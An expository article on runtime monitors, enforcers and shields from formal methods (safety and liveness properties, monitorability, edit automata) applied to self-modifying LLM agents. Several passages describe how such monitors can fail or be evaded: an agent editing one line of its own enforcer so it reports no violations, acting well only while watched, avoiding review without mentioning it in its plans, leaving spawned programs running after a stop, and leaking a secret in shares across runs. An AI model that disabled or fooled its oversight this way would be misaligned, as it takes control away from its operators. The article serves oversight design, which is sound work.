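# Runtime monitors and shields as enforceable safety rules for agents that modify themselves

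## What are monitors, shields and self-modifying agents?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program while it runs and reports when that program breaks a stated rule. A shield also watches, but it sits between the program and the world and blocks or replaces actions that would break the rule. Both come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects and proves statements about them. Much of the work in formal methods happens before a program starts. Model checking, for instance, searches every run that a model of the program could produce. Runtime verification, a name that dates from a 2001 workshop, checks only the current run. It establishes nothing about runs that never occurred, but it does not need a complete model of the program. This is an advantage with agents that run on large language models, because nobody has a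 complete model of these agents.

Some of these agents can now edit their own code. If the monitor's code is within their reach, they can edit that too.

### The agent loop

An agent is a program that repeats a cycle of observation, decision and action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The language model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which can be after hundreds of calls.

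The model only produces text. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions, so a check can run between the model's request and its execution. Codex's sandbox limits the files and network connections that commands run through its own shell tool can reach, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Traces, properties and three rules

A coding agent's work might consist of four kinds of event: `edit` (the agent changes the code), `test_pass` (the test suite runs and passes), `deploy` (the agent puts the code into service) and `review` (a person examines what the agent deployed). But the shell tool in Codex, for example, receives commands as text, so software has to recognise which commands are deployments and which are edits. This step is called event labelling, and a rule about deployments is only as reliable as the labelling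 that identifies them.

A trace is the sequence of events that one run produces. It is finite if the run stops and infinite if it never does. Infinite traces matter because some agents are meant to run indefinitely. A property is the set of traces that satisfy a given rule. For example, the property "no deployments" is the set of all traces in which `deploy` does not occur.

Three rules for the coding agent look much alike in English:

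- Rule A: never deploy unless the tests have passed since the last edit.
- Rule B: every deployment is eventually reviewed.
- Rule C: every deployment is reviewed within three events.

The English leaves gaps. Rule A does not settle whether the agent may deploy before its first edit, and rule B does not settle whether one review can serve two deployments. Linear temporal logic, the standard notation in runtime verification, forces the author of a rule to decide. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

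- *Always*: "always not `deploy`" means that the agent does not deploy now or at any later point.
- *Eventually*: "eventually `review`" means that a review happens now or at some later point, with no date attached.
- *Next*: "next `test_pass`" means that the very next event is a passing test run.
- *Until*: "not `deploy` until `test_pass`" means that the agent holds off deploying up to the moment the tests pass, and that the tests do pass at some point.

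Next and until are enough to define the other two. "Eventually p" abbreviates "true until p", and "always p" abbreviates "not eventually not p".

Rule B is then "always (if `deploy`, then eventually `review`)". The events don't identify which deployment a review concerns, so one review satisfies the formula for every deployment before it. An operator who wants one review per deployment needs more detailed events. Rule C replaces "eventually `review`" with a bounded version, in which at least one of the next three events must be `review`.

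Rule A can be written as "always (if `edit`, then not `deploy` until `test_pass`)", using a weak form of "until" that allows the wait to last forever. The standard "until" also requires that the tests eventually pass, so an agent that edited a program, failed to get it working and gave up would violate the rule without having deployed anything. Whether the start of the run counts as an edit is a matter of convention. If it does, the agent cannot deploy before its first passing test.

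### From watching to preventing

A monitor reads a trace as it unfolds and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines it as a function from finite traces to these three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. The first two verdicts are therefore final. A finite trace with the verdict "violated" is called a bad prefix.

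Suppose the coding agent produces `edit`, `test_pass`, `deploy`, `edit`, `test_pass`, `edit`, `deploy`. At the sixth event, the monitor reports a violation of rule C because none of the three events since the first deployment was a review. At the seventh, it reports a violation of rule A because the agent has deployed without a passing test since its last edit. The verdict on rule B is still "undecided", and would stay so after a thousand more events without a review, because one could still come. The verdict would also stay "undecided" if the eighth event were a review, because the agent could deploy again without a later review.

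The same contrast between rules with and without a deadline appears when time is measured by a clock. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats an unmet obligation with a time limit as undecided until the limit passes and as false from then on. Its monitor reports an open obligation as "not yet violated", so it raises no alarm before the response is due. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that a monitor can avoid undecided verdicts and always answer true or false, with a level of confidence, if the system is a finite-state Markov chain, a process that moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities. This assumption may not hold for an agent that rewrites itself, because a rewrite can change the probabilities.

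Programmers usually build a monitor as a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state, according to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021). Three states are enough for rule A. The machine starts in "untested". A `test_pass` moves it to "tested", and an `edit` moves it back to "untested". A `deploy` changes nothing in "tested", but in "untested" it moves the machine to "violated", where it stays. The monitor only needs to store its current state, not the trace.

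An enforcer is a monitor that can also stop the agent, or suppress, replace or insert actions. It belongs between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. If the model requests a deployment while the rule A machine is in "untested", the enforcer can end the run, drop the request, run the tests instead, or run the tests first and allow the deployment if they pass.

A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute in advance from a rule and a model of the environment. It allows only actions from which the agent can still keep the rule. The model matters for rule C, for example, if the reviewer checks only after every tenth event, so the first review comes at event eleven at the earliest. An agent that deploys at event four has not yet broken rule C, but it can no longer keep it, because event seven will come before the review even if the agent does nothing more. A shield whose model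 includes the review schedule blocks deployment at event four and permits it at event eight, nine or ten. A monitor without such a model reports the problem only at event seven, when the code is already in service.

Monitors, enforcers and shields deal with an agent's actions, while a modification gate accepts or rejects changes that the agent proposes to itself, before they take effect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into four steps: diagnosing a limitation, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and installing the accepted ones. The gate is the evaluation step. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the old program keeps running if the gate admits nothing in a round. Gating is harder than enforcement, because an enforcer for rule A only has to recognise a forbidden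 deployment when it comes, while a gate has to assess what a program might do in future runs.

### What an agent can change about itself

A self-modifying agent makes changes to its own parts that persist into later runs. A reminder to run the tests on the current task does not count, and neither does a growing log file. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such agents in *Hyperagents*. Their programs rewrote both the part that solves tasks and the part that does the rewriting, but could not change the evaluator, the task data or the underlying language model.

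What such an agent can change falls into five levels, from the shallowest to the deepest.

1. *Prompts and memory.* These are often plain files. Codex, for example, can read its model instructions from a file that the user's configuration names. Pu and colleagues describe a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches, notices the pattern, and adds a standing instruction to its own prompt to run tests before submission. This is close to rule A, but in a form with no force behind it: the model can fail to follow the instruction, and a later revision can delete it.

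2. *Tools and surrounding code.* Wei and colleagues separate this level from the first by the role of what the agent edits, whatever language it is in. New text that the model interprets is a shallow change. A new implementation of a tool, or of the loop that decides when the agent continues, recovers or stops, is a deeper one. In one demonstration that they recount, an agent working on office spreadsheets wrote its own lookup and summary tools and kept them for later tasks. Its tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, although the task took 54.9 percent longer.

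3. *Weights*, the numbers that a language model acquires in training. Wei and colleagues hold them fixed by definition; Pu and colleagues include them. An agent can also reach its weights indirectly. In another example from Pu and colleagues, the coding agent revises the prompt that selects its training examples, and so changes how later versions of itself learn.

4. *The code that evaluates the agent.* This covers the scoring, the checks on outcomes and the records behind them. Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its internal critics but place the final assessment outside everything it can edit. Pu and colleagues give the reason: if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures and no gain in performance.

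5. *The code that enforces rules on the agent*: the monitor, the enforcer or shield, the modification gate, and the permissions and logs on which they rely.

The fifth level is closer to the second than the numbering suggests. Wei and colleagues count sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs among the ordinary functions of a harness. An agent free to revise its whole harness could therefore edit its own enforcement, unless someone made an exception. For robots, they recommend making emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks impossible for the agent to change.

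An agent doesn't have to go through the levels in order. Its write perimeter is everything it can change, whether files, memory, configuration, weights or services, and its permissions determine that perimeter regardless of what the designers intended. If a shell command can write to the file that holds the enforcer, the agent can reach the fifth level with one command, without changing its prompts, tools or weights. The machine for rule A has three states. Changing a single line so that the machine starts in "tested" and ignores edits would let every deployment through, and its reports would show no violations.

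Holding an agent to a rule raises two questions. The first is which rules an enforcer can guarantee, even for an agent that never changes. The second is whether those guarantees still hold once the agent can rewrite its own code, including the code around the monitor.

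## Which parts of "safe" can be checked while an agent runs?

We need to settle whether software can recognise a violation from the events so far before considering, in the next section, whether it can block one. In the coding agent's trace, the monitor reported violations of rules A and C at particular events, but its verdict on rule B stayed "undecided". A more sophisticated monitor would have done no better, because the difference comes from the rules.

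### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, informally distinguished safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. They generalize the two questions that proofs about ordinary programs had addressed, whether a program can stop with a wrong answer and whether it stops at all. Lamport needed the more general versions because programs made of several processes that run side by side often have no reason to stop. He explains in a note on the paper that he took both terms from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems in which they have other meanings.

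"Safety" in this sense is not specifically about harm. For example, safety properties include "the agent never writes a comment in French" but not "the agent eventually warns the operator about the gas leak."

The exact definitions that most later work uses come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat every trace as infinite, and model a run that stops as one that repeats its last state for ever. For a property P, they define:

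- P is a safety property if every infinite trace σ outside P has a finite start, its first i events, such that no infinite trace with that start is in P.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite trace α there is an infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

The finite start in the definition of safety is called a bad prefix. Rule A is a safety property because any trace that breaks it contains a deployment of untested code, and nothing the agent does later can change that. Rule B is a liveness property because, whatever the agent has done so far, adding a review followed by endless edits gives a trace that satisfies the rule.

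The bad thing that a safety property rules out has to happen at an identifiable point, but the good thing that a liveness property requires does not. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a process that makes progress infinitely often, where the good thing is an infinite collection of events. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) explain that an observer can always detect the violation of a safety property from a finite prefix of a trace, but can never detect the violation of a liveness property that way. Only the set of all traces, which corresponds to a rule that forbids nothing, is both a safety property and a liveness property.

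Alpern and Schneider acknowledge that nobody can prove these definitions capture the intuition, because "good thing" and "bad thing" have no exact meaning. But they argue that liveness could not be defined more broadly. If a rule left some finite trace with no acceptable continuation, that trace would itself be a bad thing, and the rule would be partly a safety property.

### Every rule has a safety part

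Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is nevertheless the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property, so a trace satisfies the rule exactly when it satisfies both parts. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties correspond to closed sets and liveness properties to dense sets. The same argument works with bad prefixes:

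1. Let S be the set of infinite traces that contain no bad prefix of P. This is a safety property, because a trace outside S starts with a bad prefix, and so does every other trace with the same start. Every trace in P is also in S.
2. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside S. The only traces missing from L are those that are in S but not in P.
3. A trace that is in both S and L must then be in P. Since P lies inside both sets, their intersection is exactly P.
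4. L is a liveness property. Take any finite trace α. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, α is a bad prefix, so every continuation lies outside S and is therefore in L.

For example, the strict form of rule A also requires the tests to pass at some point after every edit, counting the start of the run as an edit. A finite trace is a bad prefix of this rule only if it contains a deployment of untested code, because tests that haven't passed yet could still pass later. The safety part S is therefore the ordinary, weak form of rule A.

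The construction gives the liveness part as "either the tests eventually pass after every edit, or the agent at some point deploys untested code". The odd-looking second half is a by-product of the proof. The simpler "the tests eventually pass after every edit" works just as well, so a rule can have more than one liveness part.

The strict rule has the same bad prefixes as the weak rule, S, so a monitor that looks for violations of the strict rule is in effect a monitor for the weak one. An agent that gives up before the tests pass has broken the strict rule, but not at any particular event.

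Some ways of splitting a rule leave no part that a monitor can check. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that traces can contain at least two different states. For example, "never deploy" splits into "either the agent never deploys, or the run ends in endless edits" and "either the agent never deploys, or the run ends in endless reviews". No run can end in both endless edits and endless reviews, so the two halves together forbid deployment, but neither half has a bad prefix. S, the smallest safety property that contains the rule, determines which violations a monitor can detect.

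### The monitor for rule A

The three-state machine for rule A fits in a small table. Each row is a current state, each column is the next event, and each cell gives the resulting state.

| Current state | `edit` | `test_pass` | `deploy` | `review` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untested (start) | untested | tested | violated | untested |
| tested | untested | tested | tested | tested |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

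Suppose the agent produces `edit`, `test_pass`, `deploy`, `edit`, `deploy`. The machine starts in "untested" and stays there after the first edit. The passing test moves it to "tested", and the first deployment leaves it there. The second edit moves it back to "untested". The second deployment then moves it to "violated", and no later event can move it out.

After four events the agent could still have run the tests, so only the full sequence of five is a bad prefix. The machine reports the violation as early as possible. Rule A concerns only the order of events, so the machine can report a violation even when the code has no flaws.

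This monitor outputs "undecided" in both "untested" and "tested". It can never output "satisfied", because an agent that has kept the rule for a million events can still break it at the next one. For a safety property, "undecided" still means that the agent has not broken the rule so far.

### Three verdicts, and rules that never get one

Engineers can generate these machines automatically. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives a procedure that turns any formula of linear temporal logic into a monitor with the three verdicts, called true, false and inconclusive.

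They argue that a monitor with only two outputs would mislead, and illustrate this with a common bug in C++. A C++ program creates certain objects before its main function starts, in an order that the language does not specify. If the program starts a new thread during this phase, the thread may rely on an object that does not exist yet. The rule is "no `spawn` until `init`", where `spawn` starts a thread and `init` marks the end of the set-up. If `spawn` comes first, the program has permanently broken the rule. If `init` comes first, the program has permanently satisfied it. Until one of these happens, a monitor with two outputs would have to report success or failure while both are still possible.

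The procedure translates the formula and its negation into two automata that read infinite traces. In each automaton, it marks the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite continuation. It then runs both on the finite trace so far. If the automaton for the formula can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation satisfies the rule, and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation can no longer be in one, no continuation breaks the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided". Finally, the procedure merges the two automata into one machine with as few states as possible.

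In the worst case, the size of that machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tried the procedure on 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications, most of them from real designs, and did not encounter the worst case. For formulas where the monitor could report a result, its number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

For 43 of the 97 formulas (44 by a later count in the same paper), the procedure produced a single-state machine that always outputs "undecided". Bauer and colleagues describe these cases with two counterparts to the bad prefix. A prefix is good if every continuation of it satisfies the rule. It is ugly if no continuation can ever become a good or bad prefix, so there is no reason to keep monitoring. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, which means that a final verdict always remains possible.

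Rule B fails this test from the start. After any finite trace, a `review` followed by endless edits would satisfy the rule, and a `deploy` followed by endless edits would violate it. Every finite trace is therefore ugly, and the minimal monitor for rule B is one of those single-state machines, which always outputs "undecided".

Monitors can check some rules that are not safety properties, contrary to a popular belief that Bauer and colleagues set out to correct. "The agent eventually finishes" is a liveness property, but a monitor can report that it is satisfied as soon as the agent finishes. Rules like this, where every satisfying trace has a good prefix, are called co-safety properties. Some monitorable rules are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example, with the same structure as one from Bauer and colleagues, is "either the agent works only in the sandbox or on the test server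 until it hands over, or it stays in the sandbox forever". A handover gives the verdict "satisfied", and work anywhere else before the handover gives "violated". The monitor outputs "undecided" forever if the agent stays on the test server forever, which breaks the rule, or stays in the sandbox forever, which satisfies it.

So calling a rule "monitorable" guarantees only that a monitor could still reach a verdict. An operator who wants an alarm whenever the agent breaks the rule needs the rule to be a safety property.

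### What a deadline buys and what it costs

Rule C is a safety property because it has a deadline. Any trace that breaks the rule contains a deployment followed by three events without a review, and the trace up to and including the third of those events is a bad prefix.

Its monitor needs five states: "clear", "three left", "two left", "one left" and "violated". A deployment moves the machine from "clear" to "three left". Each later event without a review lowers the count, and the machine enters "violated" when the count runs out. A review before then returns it to "clear". A second deployment during the countdown does not restart it, because the earliest unreviewed deployment has the earliest deadline, and a review that meets that deadline also meets the later ones. A deadline of k events needs k + 2 states, and a longer deadline does not make the machine harder to build.

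Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes the same approach in computer security. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever is not a safety property, because access could always come later. If the operator sets a maximum waiting time, the rule becomes a safety property, because any wait longer than the maximum is a bad prefix.

Rule C is stricter than rule B. Every trace that satisfies rule C also satisfies rule B, but rule C rules out some good behaviour along with the bad. Suppose the agent produces `deploy`, `edit`, `edit`, `test_pass`, `review`. Rule B allows this trace, but the monitor for rule C reports a violation at the fourth event, and the verdict stays "violated" even if the review at the fifth is thorough and finds the code sound. How much good behaviour rule C excludes depends on the deadline somebody chose. With a deadline of three events, the monitor reports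 many reviews that are merely slow. Raising the deadline to three thousand would avoid most of those reports, but a deployment that nobody will ever review would then go unreported for three thousand events.

Neither an unspecified deadline nor a limit on the average delay avoids this choice. A rule that requires only that some deadline exists is still a liveness property, because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it with a review followed by endless edits. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a paper on rules about whole sets of runs, considers a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system. No finite set of observations can refute that limit, however slow the responses, because enough quick responses in other runs would bring the mean down. A limit on the maximum response time, however, is a safety property.

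Rule C measures its deadline by counting events, but an agent that deploys and then does nothing produces none. In Alpern and Schneider's model, the run continues by repeating its last state, so the count still reaches the deadline. A real monitor that runs only when the agent acts would wait for ever. The usual remedy is to add clock ticks to the trace as events, which makes the monitor for rule C only as dependable as its clock. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, argues that "something good happens soon" has many characteristics of a safety property because time keeps moving.

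### Six demands on an AI system

People who ask for a safe AI system usually have several demands, which differ in what a monitor can determine about them. The table lists six common demands and the observation, if any, that would change a monitor's verdict on each from "undecided".

| Demand | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Never sends data outside | Safety property | A forbidden transmission ("violated") |
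| Stops within k steps of a stop command | Safety property | An action after the kth step ("violated") |
| Eventually finishes the task | Liveness property | Completion ("satisfied") |
| Can always still be corrected | Claim about possible futures | Nothing in a single trace |
| Leaks no secret | Hyperproperty: compares several traces | Nothing in a single trace |
| Has good intentions | Not a property of traces | Nothing in any set of traces |

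Schneider draws a monitor for a rule similar to "never sends data outside", namely "no `Send` after a `FileRead`". The monitor has two states, one for before the program has read a file and one for after, and it rejects any transmission in the second state. For most AI agents, "never sends data outside" needs a list of permitted destinations, because an agent whose language model runs on someone else's server sends data outside at every step. With that list, the monitor can report each forbidden transmission as it happens, but not one that is mislabeled or that it never receives as an event.

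*"Stops within k steps of a stop command"* resembles rule C, except that the agent violates it by acting. An agent that does nothing after the command therefore complies, and the monitor can detect a violation without a clock. A clock is needed if the operator cares about time, since an agent with one permitted step left could wait a week before taking it. The operator also has to decide whether the rule covers other programs the agent has started. If it doesn't, the agent may stop while they continue, and the monitor will report no violation. Without the number k, the rule would require only that the agent eventually stop, and no amount of further activity would prove a violation.

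A monitor can confirm that an agent "eventually finishes the task" but can never refute it, since an agent that has made no progress for a month might finish tomorrow. If the agent must eventually finish every task in an endless supply, the demand has the form of rule B and the monitor cannot confirm it either. Alpern and Schneider point out that "the program ends with the right answer" splits into the safety property "it never ends with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "it ends". For the coding agent, the safety part, which is easier to check, could be "never reports completion while a test is failing". The operator can turn the rest into a safety property by setting a limit on time or money. Somebody still has to define what counts as finishing, because the message that ends the Codex loop shows only that the model has requested nothing further, and the work may be unfinished.

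### Demands that no single run can settle

"Can always still be corrected" means that at every point of a run, the operator's correction takes effect in at least one possible continuation. The other continuations need not contain a correction, and the operator may never attempt one in most of them. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement of the same form, that at least one run from every starting state terminates, though not every run has to, and no property of single traces can express this requirement.

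An agent that obeys every correction and one that ignores them all can produce exactly the same trace if the operator issues no corrections, so a monitor that reads only the trace cannot tell them apart. Observing more runs without corrections would not help. Even if no correction succeeds in a large collection of runs, one might succeed in a run that nobody has observed.

Operators can monitor substitutes for the requirement that an agent remain correctable. One substitute is the rule "every correction takes effect within k steps", which is a safety property. The operator can test it by issuing practice corrections. A success shows that the agent was correctable at that moment. A failure shows that the rule was broken, but a different correction might still have worked. Another substitute is a list of prohibitions, such as "never revokes the operator's access" and "never edits the code that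 receives corrections". A monitor can check each of these, but the list covers only the ways of losing control that its author thought of. Checking whether the agent remains correctable requires a model of what it could do next, which a monitor alone doesn't have.

A monitor can't check "leaks no secret" for another reason. Suppose an agent holds a password ending in 7 and prints the digit 7. If it would print 7 whatever the password was, it has leaked nothing, but if it prints the password's last digit, it has leaked that digit. The trace is the same in both cases, which differ only in what the agent would have printed with a different password. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it accepts or rejects a whole system rather than a single run.

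One such rule is noninterference. In its original form, it requires that deleting every command from users with access to secrets would change nothing that other users observe. Another is observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike. The "bad thing" that violates this rule is a pair of traces, one from each run. Clarkson and Schneider show that when k traces are always enough to reveal a violation, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. A tester can therefore run two copies of an agent with the same instructions but different passwords, and have a monitor compare what they send out.

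Language models complicate this comparison because they usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can differ even with the same password. The tester has to either fix the random choices or accept a looser rule that permits some randomness. Clarkson and Schneider examine one family of looser rules, which require every public observation to be compatible with many possible secrets. They prove that no finite set of finite observations can show that a system breaks such a rule.

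Leaks can also be spread over time. In another of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per run. Each run is harmless by itself because all k shares are needed to reconstruct the secret. A monitor could catch this leak only if it kept records across sessions.

A program that changes can also break secrecy by losing some of its possible behaviours, although this never breaks a property of traces that it already satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three, so an outsider who sees a 1 cannot tell where it came from. If someone removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret bit, which leaks it even though the system does nothing it couldn't do before.

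Monitors meant to prevent leaks check a stricter rule in place of the real one, as Schneider observes. One such rule is "no `Send` after a `FileRead`", which also forbids messages that have nothing to do with the file. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the password is less strict, but it misses a password the agent has spelled backwards. A monitor that reads one trace cannot avoid both errors, though the operator can choose which one to accept.

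"Has good intentions" is not a hyperproperty either. Clarkson and Schneider point out that every property of a system modelled as a set of traces is a hyperproperty, so their framework covers everything about behaviour. But two agents could have exactly the same possible traces and different reasons for what they do. Both would then satisfy, or both would violate, any rule about traces or sets of traces.

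An agent that behaves well only while it expects to be watched has different possible traces from one that always behaves well, even if the two have looked identical so far. A monitor for rule A will report the first untested deployment when it happens, whatever the agent's motive, but it gives no warning beforehand. An operator might try to get a warning by adding more to the trace, such as the text a language model writes while it plans. A monitor can check that the plans never mention avoiding review, which is also a safety property. But this checks only the text, and an agent can avoid review without writing about it.

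## Which rules can be enforced as well as checked?

A monitor reports a violation of rule A only after the untested code is in service. Whether an enforcer can prevent a violation depends on the rule and on what the enforcer can do. For example, an enforcer that can delay actions can enforce some rules that one limited to halting the agent cannot.

### Enforcers that can only halt the agent

In 2000, Schneider proved that an enforcer that watches a program's steps and can only halt the program enforces nothing beyond safety properties. The argument has three steps:

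1. The enforcer observes a single run, so its decisions can depend only on that run. The rule must therefore be a property, which already excludes "leaks no secret".
2. The enforcer has no information about future events. If a trace would break the rule were the run to end there, the enforcer has to halt the program before it gets that far. A later event might have put things right, but that event may never come.
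3. Every halt comes after finitely many events, so each violating trace must have a finite start on which the enforcer can reject it.

If a rule meets these conditions, every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails at step 2. A run that ends just after a payment breaks this rule, so the enforcer would have to halt the program before every payment, even those that would have been confirmed.

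Schneider describes these enforcers as security automata, which are state machines with transitions only for permitted events. Before each step of the program, the enforcer passes the corresponding event to the automaton. If the automaton has a transition for that event, it changes state and the program takes the step. Otherwise, the enforcer halts the program. The monitor for rule A becomes a security automaton if we delete the "violated" state and every transition into it.

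Another of Schneider's automata forbids a seller, once a customer has paid, from doing anything except providing the service. It cannot make the seller provide the service, so a seller who takes the money and then does nothing still complies with the rule.

Not every safety property has an enforcer, because Schneider's method relies on assumptions that do not always hold. An enforcer has limited memory, but some rules need an unlimited amount, such as a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. The enforcer must also be able to stop further events, and the program must be unable to write to the automaton's state or transitions. This last assumption may not hold for an agent that modifies itself.

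### Why blocking everything is not enough

An enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and Schneider points out that the strictest rule permits no runs. An enforcer that halts the coding agent before its first event guarantees that the agent never deploys untested code, sends data outside or spends too much, but it also makes the agent useless.

In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker call an enforcer "conservative" if its output always complies with the rule, even if it changes or blocks runs that already comply. An enforcer that halts every run before the first action conservatively enforces any rule that the empty trace satisfies. Saying that an enforcer prevents all violations therefore means little without also saying what it lets through.

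Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require an enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always complies, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant traces unaltered. They also consider a looser version of transparency, which permits changes that don't affect a trace's meaning. Under the stricter version, enforcers that can only halt a program enforce exactly those safety properties that the empty trace satisfies and for which an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace complies. The condition on the empty trace excludes only the rule that forbids every trace, because an enforcer would break that rule even by blocking every action.

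### What an enforcer gains by holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues call an enforcer that can suppress and insert actions an edit automaton. It can also accept an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or halt the program by suppressing every action from then on.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" by buffering. It holds events back while the program continues as if they had taken effect, and releases them once the whole sequence complies. Suppose a shopping agent produces `browse`, `pay`, `browse`, `confirm`, `pay`, `browse`, and one confirmation covers all earlier payments. The automaton releases the first `browse` immediately, then holds `pay` and the second `browse` until `confirm` arrives, when it releases all three. It holds the final `pay` and `browse` until the agent produces another `confirm`.

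| Event from the agent | Events released | Events still held |
|---|---|---|
| `browse` | `browse` | none |
| `pay` | none | `pay` |
| `browse` | none | `pay`, `browse` |
| `confirm` | `pay`, `browse`, `confirm` | none |
| `pay` | none | `pay` |
| `browse` | none | `pay`, `browse` |

If the second confirmation never comes, the enforcer releases only the first four events, which comply with the rule. If it does come, the enforcer releases everything in the original order. The enforcer is therefore both sound and transparent, although the rule is a liveness property. However, one unconfirmed payment delays all the browsing that follows it.

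The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. Under the payment rule, a prefix complies if no payment in it is still waiting for confirmation. A compliant infinite trace has infinitely many such prefixes, so the enforcer never holds an event forever.

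This changes if each payment needs its own confirmation and payments overlap. Suppose the agent makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, makes payment 4, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but some payment is always outstanding, so a buffering enforcer would release nothing. Ligatti and colleagues show that a property of the same form, about a program that opens and closes resources, is not a renewal property. "The program eventually stops" is not a renewal property either. Every finite trace satisfies it, so the enforcer would release each event of an endless run as it came, even though the run as a whole violates the property.

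Edit automata have this extra power because they can delay actions. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker earlier considered enforcers that must pass on each compliant action as soon as the program produces it. Under that restriction, even edit automata enforce only safety properties if the program can produce any finite sequence of actions. They can do more if an analysis of the program has already ruled out some sequences. For example, if every run is known to end with a `stop` event, the enforcer can wait for that event and then insert actions to release any resources the program still holds.

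Edit automata are also harder to combine than security automata. An operator can enforce the rules of several security automata by running them side by side and halting the program when any of them rejects an event. When two edit automata run in sequence, the second may insert an action that breaks the first one's rule.

An enforcer can buffer an action only if nothing outside the enforcer needs that action in the meantime. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, an enforcer cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send it. Rule B, under which every deployment is eventually reviewed, has the same form as the payment rule and runs into this problem. The reviewer examines what the agent has deployed, so an enforcer that holds the deployment back until the review will wait forever.

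### Events that an enforcer can observe but not prevent

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish controllable events, which an enforcer can prevent by halting the system, from events it can only observe. The standard example of the latter is the tick of a clock.

Some safety properties with time limits can be enforced, and others cannot. For example, one rule forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure, and another requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Both are safety properties, but only the login rule is enforceable. After a failure, the enforcer counts ticks and prevents logins until enough time has passed. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the system still complies with the delivery rule, because a delivery could come before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the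 system breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot prevent that tick.

Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety. Every violating trace must have a bad prefix, meaning one after which a violation is unavoidable, that ends in an action the enforcer could have refused. An enforcer can hold an AI agent to the rule "no action later than ten seconds after a stop command", because it can refuse any late action. It cannot enforce "a person reviews every deployment within ten minutes" by waiting to see whether the review happens, because the violation would occur when the clock passes the deadline, which the enforcer can observe but not prevent. Unless a timely review is guaranteed, the enforcer would have to block the deployment.

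Schneider noticed the problem with clocks and proposed counting the program's own steps instead of seconds. A halted program takes no more steps, and Schneider treats its run as a finite trace, so the count never reaches the limit. But halting the program can satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. For example, an enforcer can keep rule C by halting the coding agent two events after an unreviewed deployment. The third event never happens, but the unreviewed code stays in service.

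Basin and colleagues also studied whether a program can determine in advance if a rule is enforceable. A program can do this for rules that a finite-state machine can express, and if the rule is enforceable, it can also construct the enforcer. Deciding enforceability for these rules is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rule, though the time may grow exponentially. For context-free rules, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

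### Rules that no program can check

Some safety properties are unenforceable because no program can always recognise a violation. For example, "Never deploy a program that would run for ever" is a safety property, because the forbidden deployment is a bad prefix. But Turing's halting problem result implies that no enforcer can always tell which programs would run for ever.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, took such limits into account when they compared three ways to enforce a rule: analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it, and rewriting it. Ligatti and colleagues summarise the main results from a 2003 version of that work:

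- Static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs.
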